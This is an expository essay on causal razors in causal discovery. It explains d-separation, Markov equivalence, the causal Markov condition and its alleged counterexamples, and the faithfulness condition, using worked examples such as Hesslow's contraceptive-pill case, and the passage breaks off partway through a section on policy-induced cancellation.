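# Causal Razors: Simplicity Assumptions in Causal Discovery, as Rules of Method and as Claims About the World

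## Causal graphs and why one distribution fits many of them

Causal discovery means inferring which variables cause which from observation alone. A medical researcher may have records of smoking, diabetes, pregnancy, contraceptive pill use and stroke for thousands of women, and want to know which of these affect which others. A randomised trial would settle much of this, but nobody can assign women at random to smoke or become pregnant. The researcher can still see which variables vary together, and which of those associations disappear among women with the same value of a third variable. Causal discovery methods use this pattern to infer which causes could have produced it.

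More than one arrangement of causes always fits the same distribution, and usually many do. To choose among them, the researcher has to assume something about what causal structures are like. Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, calls such assumptions "causal razors", after Ockham's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simpler of two competing hypotheses.

A causal graph represents one hypothesis about what causes what. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A cause is direct if its influence does not run wholly through other variables in the graph. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and the variables one can reach from X by following arrows forwards are its descendants. The true graph is the one that describes the process that generated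 the data.

Such graphs also presuppose causal sufficiency, meaning that every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured. Without it, two variables could be associated only because of an unmeasured common cause, and an arrow between them would be a mistake. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) points out that either assumption can fail in practice. More general graphs allow for feedback and hidden causes, but most work on razors sets both complications aside.

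On the other side of the comparison stands the joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. Much of the theory supposes that the investigator knows this distribution exactly, as if the sample were infinite. What matters about it here is its conditional independences. X is independent of Y given Z when

P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z),

so that for someone who already knows Z, learning Y makes no difference to the prediction of X. Z may be one variable, several or none. With none, the condition is ordinary independence.

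### Chains, forks and colliders

Two arrows can meet at a middle variable in only three ways. In a chain, X → Y → Z, X influences Z through Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob controls the gas level and the gas level affects the flame. The knob and the flame are associated, but a cook who knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame by looking at the knob.

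In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the middle variable is a common cause. Plus Magazine gives the example of affluence, which affects both how much green space an area has and how healthy its residents are. Greener areas would tend to have healthier residents even if green space had no effect on health. If affluence were the only connection, there would be no association between green space and health among equally affluent areas.

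Chains and forks therefore produce the same pattern, in which the two ends are dependent but become independent given the middle. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the two ends are independent but become dependent given the middle. For example, the grill's flame needs both gas and a working igniter. Knowing whether the gas is on doesn't help predict whether the igniter works, so these two causes are independent. But if the cook sees no flame and knows that the igniter works, the gas must be off. Gas and igniter are therefore associated among occasions with no flame, although not overall. Conditioning on something further downstream can have the same effect, since raw meat from the grill is evidence that there was no flame.

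The criterion called d-separation, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, extends these observations to graphs of any size. A path between two variables is any run of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

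Z d-separates X and Y when it blocks every path between them. A graph entails exactly the independences that correspond to its d-separations.

The causal Markov condition links graph and distribution by requiring that every conditional independence entailed by the true graph hold in the distribution. The condition follows if each variable depends only on its parents and on a random disturbance independent of all the other disturbances. A graph is Markovian for a given distribution if every conditional independence it entails holds there, and investigators who accept the condition discard every graph that is not Markovian.

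### Graphs that entail the same independences

If a graph contains only two variables, X and Y, and they are associated, neither X → Y nor Y → X entails any independence. Any joint distribution can be factored in both orders, P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), so either arrow can account for any association between them. For example, suppose both variables are binary, X is 1 half the time, and Y matches X with probability 0.8 whether X is 0 or 1. The joint distribution would be the same if Y were 1 half the time and X matched Y with probability 0.8 whether Y was 0 or 1.

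Graphs that entail the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved around 1990, in a paper now online as *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. A collider X → Y ← Z is unshielded when no arrow joins X and Z.

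These two features both affect the independences, which is the easier part of the theorem to show. Two variables are joined by an arrow exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. Where X and Z are both adjacent to Y but not to each other, every set that d-separates X from Z contains Y if Y is the middle of a chain or fork, and excludes Y if Y is a collider. It is harder to show that nothing else about the arrows matters. So the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z form one class, and the collider X → Y ← Z is the only graph in its class.

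The size of the estimated effects can't identify the right model either, though researchers sometimes hope it will. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, examine a standard psychology design with a predictor X, an outcome Y, and a mediator M that supposedly transmits part of the effect. The correlations are 0.10 between X and M, 0.74 between X and Y, and 0.47 between M and Y. With an arrow from M to Y, the indirect effect of X through M is only 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. With that arrow reversed, the indirect effect runs from X through Y to M and is 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65. Reviewers ask for such reversals to find a "winning" model, but both models fit the correlations equally well, as do four others. Without assuming causal sufficiency, there are 109 candidates instead of six.

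Markov equivalence leaves more ambiguity for some kinds of graph than for others. In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, Gillispie and Perlman (2013) counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. At ten, the average class held about 3.7 graphs, and more than a quarter of the classes held only one. This average mostly reflects dense graphs, because it gives every graph equal weight and almost all graphs on many variables are dense. Real causal structures are probably sparse, and sparse graphs can leave much more ambiguity. Jahn and colleagues proved that if each variable has only a few neighbours on average, the expected size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

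Their proof uses arrows that one can reverse without leaving the equivalence class. An arrow from V to W is reversible exactly when V and W have the same parents, apart from V itself. In a sparse graph, many arrows run from a variable with no causes to a variable with no other cause, and all of these are reversible. If k such arrows share no endpoints, one can reverse each independently, so the class contains at least 2^k graphs.

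### Three variables, twenty-five graphs

Graphs that are not equivalent can also fit the same distribution. The Markov condition requires the distribution to contain every independence the graph entails, but allows it to contain others. Complete graphs, which have an arrow between every pair of variables, entail no independences because no set d-separates adjacent variables, so they are Markovian for every distribution. There is one complete graph for each ordering of the variables, so with ten variables, 3,628,800 graphs satisfy the condition whatever the data. Adding an arrow to any other Markovian graph also gives a Markovian graph, provided that it creates no loop.

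For example, suppose we toss two fair coins. Let X1 be 1 if the first lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, let X3 record the second coin in the same way, and let X2 be the number of heads. X1 and X3 are independent, and no other independence holds. The number of heads depends on each coin, whether or not we know the other, and the coins are dependent given the number of heads, since they must differ if there was exactly one head.

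Three variables allow 25 causal graphs: one with no arrows, six with one arrow, twelve with two, and six with three. Three arrows can point in eight ways, but two of those form a loop and are excluded. To be Markovian here, a graph must entail no independence other than that of X1 and X3.

| Graphs | How many | What they entail | Markovian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | All three variables are independent | 0 |
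| One arrow | 6 | The unattached variable is independent of both others | 0 |
| Two arrows, meeting at X1 or X3 | 8 | X2 is independent of X1 or of X3, in some cases only given the remaining variable | 0 |
| Chain or fork with X2 in the middle | 3 | X1 and X3 are independent given X2 | 0 |
| Collider X1 → X2 ← X3 | 1 | X1 and X3 are independent | 1 |
| Three arrows (complete) | 6 | Nothing | 6 |

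Seven graphs survive, the collider and the six complete graphs. Anyone who watched the coins land would know that the collider is right, but a complete graph can generate the same distribution, so a table of results could not show which graph produced it. For example, a machine could toss a coin for X1, set X2 to either X1 or X1 + 1 with equal chance, and then set X3 to X2 − X1. Its graph has the arrows X1 → X2, X1 → X3 and X2 → X3. X1 influences X3 both directly and through X2, but X1 and X3 are independent because the two influences exactly cancel.

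The difference matters to anyone planning an intervention, because graphs that fit the same distribution can imply different effects. In *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, Lin (2019) compares a collider X → Y ← Z with a complete graph in which X and Y both cause Z. Both graphs have the same distribution, with a 30% chance that Z is 0. If a policy forces Y to be 0, that chance rises to 62.5% on the complete graph but stays at 30% on the collider, where Y is an effect of Z and not a cause. Even infinite data will not distinguish the two graphs without an experiment or information about which variable took its value first.

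### What a causal razor is

A causal razor is any assumption that narrows the set of candidate graphs for a distribution. The Markov condition counts as one, and is the weakest that Lam compares. Lam sorts razors into three rough kinds, which can overlap. Structural razors concern features of the graph or the independences it entails. One example is a preference for the fewest arrows, which in the coin case selects the collider, since it has two arrows rather than three. Parametric razors restrict the form of the distribution or of the equations behind it, for instance by requiring every effect to be linear. Algorithmic razors admit whichever graphs a particular search procedure would return.

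Some of these assumptions have little to do with simplicity. Orientation faithfulness, for example, forbids certain independences between two variables that are both adjacent to a third but not to each other, and Lam finds no obvious sense in which that makes a graph more parsimonious. An assumption is called a "razor" because it cuts down the candidates, whatever the grounds for doing so, and those grounds are often weak. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that the field has no shared standard for comparing such assumptions, and that convention has made some of them defaults while others that are no harder to defend get little discussion.

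Any razor can also be understood in two ways, which Lam calls methodological and ontological, using terms from Zhang's *A comparison of three Occam's razors for Markovian causal models* (2012). On the methodological reading, a razor is a rule to reject candidate graphs that lack a certain property. On the ontological reading, it is a claim that the true graph has that property. In the coin example, an investigator following the rule of fewest arrows drops the six complete graphs, and the corresponding claim is that none of the six describes the process that produced the numbers. If the numbers had come from the machine, the claim would be false, and an investigator who followed the rule would have picked the wrong graph and been unable to detect the error from the data.

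## The causal Markov condition and its exceptions

Suppose two geysers a mile apart erupt at irregular times, but nearly always together. Most people would suspect a common source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* uses this example to introduce the idea behind the causal Markov condition. Hans Reichenbach made the idea precise in 1956. According to his common cause principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and they are independent given that cause.

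Let A and B be the eruptions and C the common cause. As a later version of the same entry sets out, Reichenbach required that A and B be independent given C, that they be independent given the absence of C, and that C make each of them more probable. A correlation between A and B then follows, because

P(A and B) − P(A) P(B) = P(C) P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)].

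Suppose underground pressure is high half the time, and each geyser erupts with probability 0.9 in an hour of high pressure and 0.1 in any other hour. Both erupt in 41% of hours, compared with 25% if they were independent.

The causal Markov condition extends this principle from pairs of events to whole graphs. If neither of two variables causes the other and they have no common cause, every path between them contains a collider, so the condition requires them to be independent in the probability distribution. Verma and Pearl worked out the mathematics in the late 1980s. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines then made the condition a basic assumption of causal discovery in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993).

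### Three equivalent forms

Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, illustrates the condition with a garden. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, since the owner sets the sprinkler in advance by season. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet. The graph's arrows are: Season → Rain, Season → Sprinkler, Rain → Wet and Sprinkler → Wet.

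Under the global form of the condition, stated earlier, every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution. The graph here has two d-separations, so Rain and Sprinkler are independent given Season, and Season and Wet are independent given both Rain and Sprinkler.

The local form requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents, and here it gives the same two independences. Rain's only non-descendant besides its parent is Sprinkler, so Rain must be independent of Sprinkler given Season. Wet's only non-descendant besides its parents is Season, so Wet must be independent of Season given Rain and Sprinkler.

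The third form is a factorisation, in which the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents:

P(Season, Rain, Sprinkler, Wet) = P(Season) P(Rain | Season) P(Sprinkler | Season) P(Wet | Rain, Sprinkler).

Any distribution can be written as a similar product, but in general the last two factors are P(Sprinkler | Season, Rain) and P(Wet | Season, Rain, Sprinkler). Each independence removes one variable from one of these factors. With four seasons and three yes-or-no variables, specifying an unrestricted distribution requires 31 numbers, while the factorised one requires 15.

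The forms are equivalent for every causal graph. The global form implies the local one because a variable's parents d-separate it from all its other non-descendants. If a path to a non-descendant starts through a parent, that parent blocks it. If it starts through a child, two arrows must meet at a collider somewhere along the path, and the collider blocks it. The local form implies the factorisation because one can list the variables with causes before effects, expand their joint distribution by the chain rule, and drop all but the parents from the variables each factor conditions on. The last step, from the factorisation to the global form, is harder, and Verma and Pearl proved it in 1988.

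### Deriving the condition from independent noise

One can derive the condition from a picture of how causes work. Suppose an equation fixes the value of each variable from its parents and a noise term, which stands for every influence that the graph omits:

- Season = U1
- Rain = f2(Season, U2)
- Sprinkler = f3(Season, U3)
- Wet = f4(Rain, Sprinkler, U4)

In Pearl's version, U4 includes a burst pipe that could wet the pavement on a dry day and a plastic sheet that could keep it dry in the rain. Suppose also that the four noise terms are independent of one another.

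When the season is fixed, Rain varies only with U2 and Sprinkler only with U3. U2 and U3 are independent, so Rain and Sprinkler are independent given Season. The same reasoning covers any acyclic graph. A variable's noise term affects only that variable and its descendants, so its non-descendants depend only on other noise terms and carry no information about this one. Once the parents are fixed, only its own noise can change the variable. The variable is therefore independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which is the local form of the Markov condition. The proof works for any functions and for any distribution of each noise term.

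The derivation depends on the independence of the noise terms, which can fail in several ways. If the owner also turns off the sprinkler when the barometer falls, and falling pressure brings rain, air pressure is an unmeasured common cause. It enters both U2 and U3, so Rain and Sprinkler stay correlated within a season. Sampling only days with wet pavement has a similar effect, since the sprinkler was probably on if the pavement is wet and it hasn't rained. Even without an omitted common cause or such selection, the derivation still needs the assumption that no correlation between noise terms arises without a causal reason.

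The variables also have to be well chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against variables that overlap in meaning, such as two sums that share a term, and against variables that are too coarse. For example, suppose season screens off rain from the sprinkler, but the records distinguish only the warm and cold halves of the year. It rains on 60% of spring days and 20% of summer days, and the sprinkler runs on 20% of spring days and 60% of summer days. The chance of rain is then 40% on all warm-half days but 30% on those when the sprinkler runs, so "warm half" does not screen off rain from the sprinkler.

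Whether the condition is a theorem or an assumption depends on where one starts. Pearl treats it as a theorem about equations with independent noise. In his view, large-scale systems are deterministic, and a model satisfies the condition once it includes enough variables to leave the omitted influences independent. Kugler and colleagues likewise write that the condition holds "by construction" for anyone who accepts such a model, but add that accepting one is a substantive commitment about the chosen variables. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines instead treat the condition as an empirical claim about well-chosen, large-scale variables, and defend it by pointing to randomised trials. In a drug trial, randomisation removes every cause of who gets the drug except the coin toss. If recovery is still correlated with the drug, researchers conclude that the drug affects recovery. In doing so, they already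 assume that causally unconnected variables are independent.

### Rising trends and selected samples

Some correlations seem to lack a causal explanation. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the past two centuries, so bread tends to be more expensive in years when the sea is higher. Neither causes the other. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001), Sober argues that two unconnected quantities will be correlated whenever both keep rising.

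One common reply is that the Markov condition concerns a probability distribution, and yearly figures are not a sample from a single distribution because their averages shift over time. If the two processes are unconnected, knowing that the price of bread was above its trend does not help predict whether sea level was above its own. Sober thinks attempts to save Reichenbach's principle fail, and that even a weaker version fails for similarities between biological species. The reply still seems sufficient for causal discovery, provided researchers deal with the trends first. If they applied the condition to the raw figures, they would have to connect bread prices and sea level by a causal path.

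In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) gives a more general answer as part of a theory that reduces causation to laws. He limits the common cause principle to quantities that a recursive set of laws governs, with independent noise terms. A set of laws is recursive if one can order the laws so that each quantity depends only on earlier ones and its own noise. The laws behind the Venetian example connect each year's bread price to the previous year's, and each year's sea level to the previous year's. They don't connect different features of the same year, so on this view the correlation is no evidence of a causal link.

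Selection on a common effect also falls outside the restricted principle. Pearl imagines a graduate school that admits anyone with either high grades or musical talent. Suppose half of all applicants have high grades, half have musical talent, and the two are independent. Among admitted students, half of those with high grades are musical, but all of those with low grades are. Papineau points out that restricting the sample destroys the independence of the noise terms, although the underlying laws stay the same. Researchers could detect the problem by adding admission to the graph if their data included rejected applicants, but the school's student records leave them out.

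### Bell correlations

Trends and selection distort the data, but quantum mechanics produces correlations that would remain however much the data improved. A source can emit two photons in an entangled state, a joint state that does not reduce to a separate state for each photon. Each photon travels to its own distant polariser, which either passes or absorbs it. For one such state, the two results always match when both polarisers are at the same angle.

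The measurements can take place so far apart that any influence between them would have to travel faster than light. The natural graph is therefore Angle 1 → Result 1 ← Source → Result 2 ← Angle 2. It entails that the two results are independent given the angles and the state of the source. John Bell proved in 1964 that no state of the source could make the results independent in this way and also produce the correlations that quantum theory predicts.

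A simplified version of the proof uses the angles 0°, 60° and 120°. If the results are independent given the source, yet always match at equal angles, each pair of photons must leave the source with "pass" or "absorb" already fixed for all three angles, because any remaining chance would sometimes produce a mismatch. Since there are only two possible results, at least two of the angles must have the same one. If experimenters choose two different angles at random, independently of the source, the results should therefore match at least a third of the time. Quantum theory predicts that they match only a quarter of the time, since cos² 60° = 1/4. Alain Aspect and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in the early 1980s, and their results agreed with quantum theory.

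One could add an arrow from one measurement to the other, but this would mean accepting an influence faster than light, and some argue that such models need finely tuned parameters. Most defenders of the condition instead restrict it to large-scale variables. Papineau explains that this restriction makes little difference in practice because entangled particles normally interact with their surroundings before anyone measures them, and the special correlations then don't show up. Unless one accepts a revised account of the causal structure, Bell's result still refutes the condition as a universal law about causes, but it gives epidemiologists and economists no particular reason to worry.

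### Cartwright's chemical factory

Nancy Cartwright argues that the trouble extends beyond quantum physics to any cause that works by chance. In *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (1999), she discusses a factory that produces a useful chemical on 80% of its runs. Whenever it succeeds, it also produces a pollutant, and otherwise it produces neither. The factory is a common cause of both, and neither causes the other. If the chemical and the pollutant were independent given that the factory is running, both would appear on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs, but they appear together on 80%.

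In terms of the derivation above, the equations for the chemical and the pollutant share one noise term, the success of the process. A defender of the condition will say that this success is itself an event, a common cause that the graph omits. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, suggest that the factory causes a chemical process to fire, which in turn causes both products. Cartwright replies that her example includes no such intermediate event. If the factory produces its effects by pure chance, nothing guarantees that it produces each one independently of the other.

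Other repairs look weaker. Gerhard Schurz objects to adding a second, hidden common cause because we would expect it to keep the chemical and the pollutant correlated even when the factory is idle, but they are not correlated then. Adding an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant would also be a mistake, since pouring the chemical into its tank by hand would put no pollutant in the other tank.

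Hausman and Woodward defend the condition more ambitiously, arguing that it is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose X does not cause Y. When the parents of X are held fixed, any remaining variation in X comes from influences on X alone, so it resembles an intervention that directly changes only X. If Y still varied with X, changing X would be a way to change Y, and X would cause Y, contrary to the supposition. X and Y must therefore be independent given the parents of X, as the local form requires.

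The factory example challenges the comparison with an intervention. When the factory is running, the success or failure of the process determines whether both the chemical and the pollutant are present. Pouring in the chemical by hand bypasses that process. One can therefore intervene on each product separately even though the causal Markov condition fails. For this reason, Cartwright denies that separate interventions support the condition in *Against Modularity, the Causal Markov Condition and Any Link Between the Two*, first published in 2002.

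Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their argument for the condition and reconstructed it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, also from 2004, they argued that violations conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still judged the proof invalid. She added that its premise is that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, rather than that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, also found the argument invalid as stated. He held that its intended conclusion is weaker than the full condition, and that a valid version would probably add little support.

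Cartwright seems to be right that manipulation doesn't prove the condition. But Hausman and Woodward point out that anyone who gives it up has to accept that the chemical and the pollutant are correlated given all their causes, that the correlation disappears when someone fills a tank by hand, and that there is nothing more to explain. Bell correlations show that something similar sometimes happens in nature. The factory example doesn't show that it happens at larger scales, because Cartwright stipulates that there is no intermediate event, while an engineer at a real plant would look for one in the temperature or the purity of the ingredients. Some philosophers of medicine still want to allow exceptions in ordinary science. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* argues for models that violate the condition where several causes contribute to one disease, a pattern it describes as widespread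 in medicine.

### In what sense the condition is a razor

The causal Markov condition never rules out a graph for having too many arrows, so it is a razor only in Lam's broad sense of narrowing the candidates. In the coin example, it eliminated every graph with fewer arrows than the correct one and kept every graph with more.

Ockham's maxim is to assume no more than necessary, and the causal Markov condition specifies what is necessary. A graph must have enough arrows to account for every dependence in the distribution. Razors that favour simpler graphs then apply only to graphs that meet this standard. Without the condition, they would always favour the graph with no arrows, whatever the data.

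The condition can be read as a rule that investigators should reject any graph that leaves a dependence unexplained, or as a claim that the true graph leaves none unexplained. A distribution alone cannot show that the claim is false, because the complete graphs satisfy the condition for every distribution. If the claim is false, investigators who follow the rule will tend to add arrows that do not exist. In the factory example, they would reject the correct graph and could draw an arrow from the chemical to the pollutant. A regulator who trusted that arrow might drain the chemical from its tank to prevent the pollution, but the pollutant would still be there.

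## Faithfulness and whether causes cancel out exactly

The causal Markov condition rules out graphs that lack necessary arrows, but it allows unnecessary ones, which the causal faithfulness condition rules out. A graph is faithful to a distribution if it entails every conditional independence in that distribution, and the causal faithfulness condition states that the true graph is faithful to the distribution it generates. This is the converse of the Markov condition, which states that every conditional independence entailed by the true graph holds in the distribution.

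The idea has had several names. Pearl called a graph a "perfect map" of such a distribution in 1988, and Pearl and Verma called the distribution "stable" in 1991. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines used "faithful" in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which became the usual term. "Stable" conveys the reasoning better. In a chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are independent given Y however strongly each variable affects the next. But in the coin machine described earlier, X1 and X3 are independent only because two influences happen to match in size, and a slight change to either influence would make X1 and X3 dependent.

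Together, the two conditions determine the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. If two graphs satisfy both conditions for the same distribution, each entails exactly the independences in that distribution, so they are Markov equivalent. An investigator who knew the distribution could therefore list its independences and discard every graph that entailed a different set. Forster, Raskutti and colleagues point out in *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* that the Markov condition alone can determine the class only if the true graph is complete. In the coin example, the Markov condition left seven graphs. Faithfulness removes the six complete ones, which do not entail that the coins are independent, and leaves the collider.

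### Hesslow's birth control example

In 1976, Germund Hesslow gave the standard example of a failure of faithfulness. Contraceptive pills can directly cause thrombosis, the formation of a clot in a blood vessel. They also lower the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which can cause it too. The true graph has the arrows Pills → Pregnancy, Pregnancy → Thrombosis and Pills → Thrombosis.

Suppose the effects are linear, and measure each variable in standard deviations from its mean. With invented numbers, much larger than any real effects, the equations might be:

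- Pregnancy = −0.5 × Pills + U
- Thrombosis = 0.2 × Pills + 0.4 × Pregnancy + V

U and V are noise terms, independent of each other and of Pills. The effect of the pill through pregnancy is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 and its direct effect is 0.2, so the total effect is zero. Substituting the first equation into the second eliminates Pills:

Thrombosis = 0.2 × Pills + 0.4 × (−0.5 × Pills + U) + V = 0.4 × U + V.

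Thrombosis is therefore independent of Pills. The graph is complete and entails no independence, so it is not faithful.

The false graph Pills → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis can produce the same correlations as the true equations. The true equations give −0.5 between pills and pregnancy, 0 between pills and thrombosis, and 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3 between pregnancy and thrombosis. The false graph gives all three if its two arrows have coefficients of −0.5 and 0.3. When the variables are normally distributed, these correlations determine the whole distribution, so the false graph fits perfectly and no amount of data would be evidence against it. Among women who are alike in pregnancy, those on the pill have more thromboses because of the pill's direct effect, but the false graph also implies this difference, because pregnancy is a collider there.

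The false graph is faithful to the distribution, but the true one is not. Papineau notes that anyone who assumes both conditions will unambiguously infer the false graph.

Both graphs imply that the pill makes no overall difference to thrombosis, but they have different implications for a woman who switches from the pill to an equally effective contraceptive with no direct effect on clotting. The switch would lower her risk of thrombosis on the true graph but make no difference on the false one. The false graph also implies that thrombosis is a cause of pregnancy. A doctor would reject that arrow using medical knowledge that is not in the correlations, but researchers who study unfamiliar variables may have no such knowledge.

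### The volume of the exceptions

The best-known defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a very special combination of numbers. Let a be the direct effect of pills on thrombosis, b the effect of pills on pregnancy, and c the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. The two routes cancel only if

a + bc = 0.

Each choice of a, b and c is a point in three-dimensional space. The points that satisfy the equation form a surface, which has no volume. If b is −0.5 and c is 0.4, a has to be exactly 0.2, and a value of 0.2001 would leave pills and thrombosis dependent. Three numbers drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of landing on the surface.

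Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the same holds for every causal graph with linear effects and normally distributed noise. Christopher Meek extended the result to discrete variables in 1995, in a paper now online as *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (2013). The proof has three main steps:

- In these models, an independence that the graph does not entail holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero, as a + bc does here.
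- The polynomial is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of parameters makes the variables dependent.
- The solutions of such a polynomial have zero volume, and a graph has only finitely many independences to consider, so all the exceptions together still have zero volume.

It follows that every graph has some faithful distribution, which had not been obvious for discrete variables. Meek was cautious about what this implies for learning from data, and suggested that the interesting difficulties there concern near violations of faithfulness.

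These theorems covered only two families of models. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, removed the restriction. Unrestricted distributions have no natural equivalent of volume, so they used a different standard of what is typical, based on the distance between distributions. They measured this distance by the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. They proved that, among all the distributions for which a given graph is Markovian, the faithful ones are open and dense. "Open" means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and "dense" means that there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one. They also note that Meek's original proof relied on a property that binary distributions do not always have, and that Meek corrected the proof in 1998.

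The proof of density starts with an unfaithful process and replaces a share λ of each variable's mechanism with the mechanism from another process in which the relevant variables are dependent. For each independence it must remove, the proof constructs a polynomial in λ that is zero wherever the independence holds. This polynomial is not zero at λ = 1, so it has only finitely many zeros. The variables are therefore dependent for all λ in some range just above 0, and even a tiny replacement breaks the cancellation.

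Boeken and colleagues also extended the zero-volume result to a broader class of parametric models, and their theorems cover graphs with unmeasured variables. They emphasise that what counts as typical depends on the standard used. For example, some sets of numbers between 0 and 1 are negligible by the topological standard but have a total length of one half. Under a looser notion of distance that statisticians often use, the set of faithful distributions is no longer always open, and the results need extra assumptions about how smooth the distributions are.

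### Zero volume and zero probability

None of these theorems shows that real causal strengths come from a smooth distribution. David Freedman and Paul Humphreys raised this objection in the 1990s. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, so a real number drawn at random would almost certainly not be rational. Yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't choose their numbers at random.

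Faithfulness can fail when a mechanism is deterministic. A hospital might give each patient an urgency level that affects both their ward and their wait, and a nurse might attach a wristband whose colour always matches the level. The graph Level → Ward, Level → Wait and Level → Wristband entails that ward and wait are independent given the level, but not that they are independent given the wristband's colour. They are independent given the colour too, because the colour reveals the level.

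A search that relied on faithfulness could do badly here. Ward is independent of level given colour, and independent of colour given level, so the search would connect ward to neither of them. No graph is faithful, so an investigator could at least notice that something was wrong.

A rule such as "the colour always matches the level" requires probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Those values have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as exact cancellations do. But switches, relays and administrative rules are common, so volume is a poor guide to how often such mechanisms occur. Kugler and colleagues also mention mechanistic relationships as a natural source of violations.

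Treating volume as probability would also count against missing arrows. The collider in Hesslow's example is equivalent to a complete graph in which the coefficient between pills and thrombosis is exactly zero, so the distributions that fit it have zero volume in the space of normal distributions over three variables. Someone who treated volume as probability throughout would conclude that every graph is complete, and faithfulness would have no use. To avoid this, a defender of faithfulness has to suppose that an arrow's strength is sometimes exactly zero but that two nonzero strengths never cancel exactly. This is plausible in many fields, since most things do not directly affect most other things, but it is an assumption about the world that the theorems don't prove.

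Nor does the argument single out faithfulness. Kugler and colleagues compare it with "covariance-faithfulness", which requires zero partial correlations, rather than independences, to match the d-separations in the graph. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after one subtracts the linear influence of other variables. The two conditions coincide for linear models with normal noise, which is the setting of the original zero-volume theorem, but otherwise neither implies the other. One of their examples has these equations:

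- X1 = N1
- X2 = X1 + N2
- X3 = 2X1 − X2 + N3

The noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Substitution gives X3 = N1 − N2 + N3, so the covariance of X2 and X3 is 1 − 1 = 0. The association between X2 and X3 through X1 exactly cancels the direct effect of X2 on X3. But if the noise is not normal, X2 and X3 are dependent, and the distribution is faithful but not covariance-faithful. Kugler and colleagues conclude that the classical justification supports both conditions equally, and that researchers prefer faithfulness mainly by convention.

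### Independent mechanisms

Another defence assumes that the mechanisms in a causal system are separate. The pill prevents pregnancy by one biological process and affects clotting by another, and pregnancy affects clotting by a third. If these processes are unconnected, we should not be able to infer the strength of the pill's direct effect on clotting (a) from the strengths of the other two effects (b and c). But if the effects cancel exactly, we can calculate it from them, since a = −bc.

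Jan Lemeire and Dominik Janzing made this idea precise in 2013 using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under their principle, describing a causal system's mechanisms together should be no shorter than describing each one separately. For example, suppose each of three unrelated coefficients takes thirty digits to write down, so the full description needs ninety. If the coefficients cancel, the description needs only sixty digits, plus a short instruction to calculate the third coefficient from the other two. The shorter description shows that the proposed mechanisms match in a way the graph does not explain. The collider that fits the same data needs no such match, so the principle favours it.

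The principle handles deterministic mechanisms better than faithfulness does. The rule for the wristband is very simple, but it has no special relation to the rule that assigns wards, so Lemeire and Janzing would not reject the hospital graph because of it. But no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, so researchers cannot apply the principle directly and have to rely on substitutes.

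The principle also gives a better reason to distrust exact cancellation than the fact that the parameter values producing it form a surface with zero volume. It explains that cancellation would be odd because one mechanism would have to match another by coincidence. But this assumes that nothing has adjusted one mechanism to fit the other, and many systems have a designer, a regulator or an evolutionary history that does so.

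### Policymakers who aim for balance

Nancy Cartwright (1999) and the economist Kevin Hoover (2001) argued that cancellation becomes probable when a policymaker wants it. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, discusses an example of this from Daniel Steel. A city improves its roads, so people drive faster, which would increase deaths. The city hires more police to enforce the speed limit, but it can afford only enough to prevent the increase.

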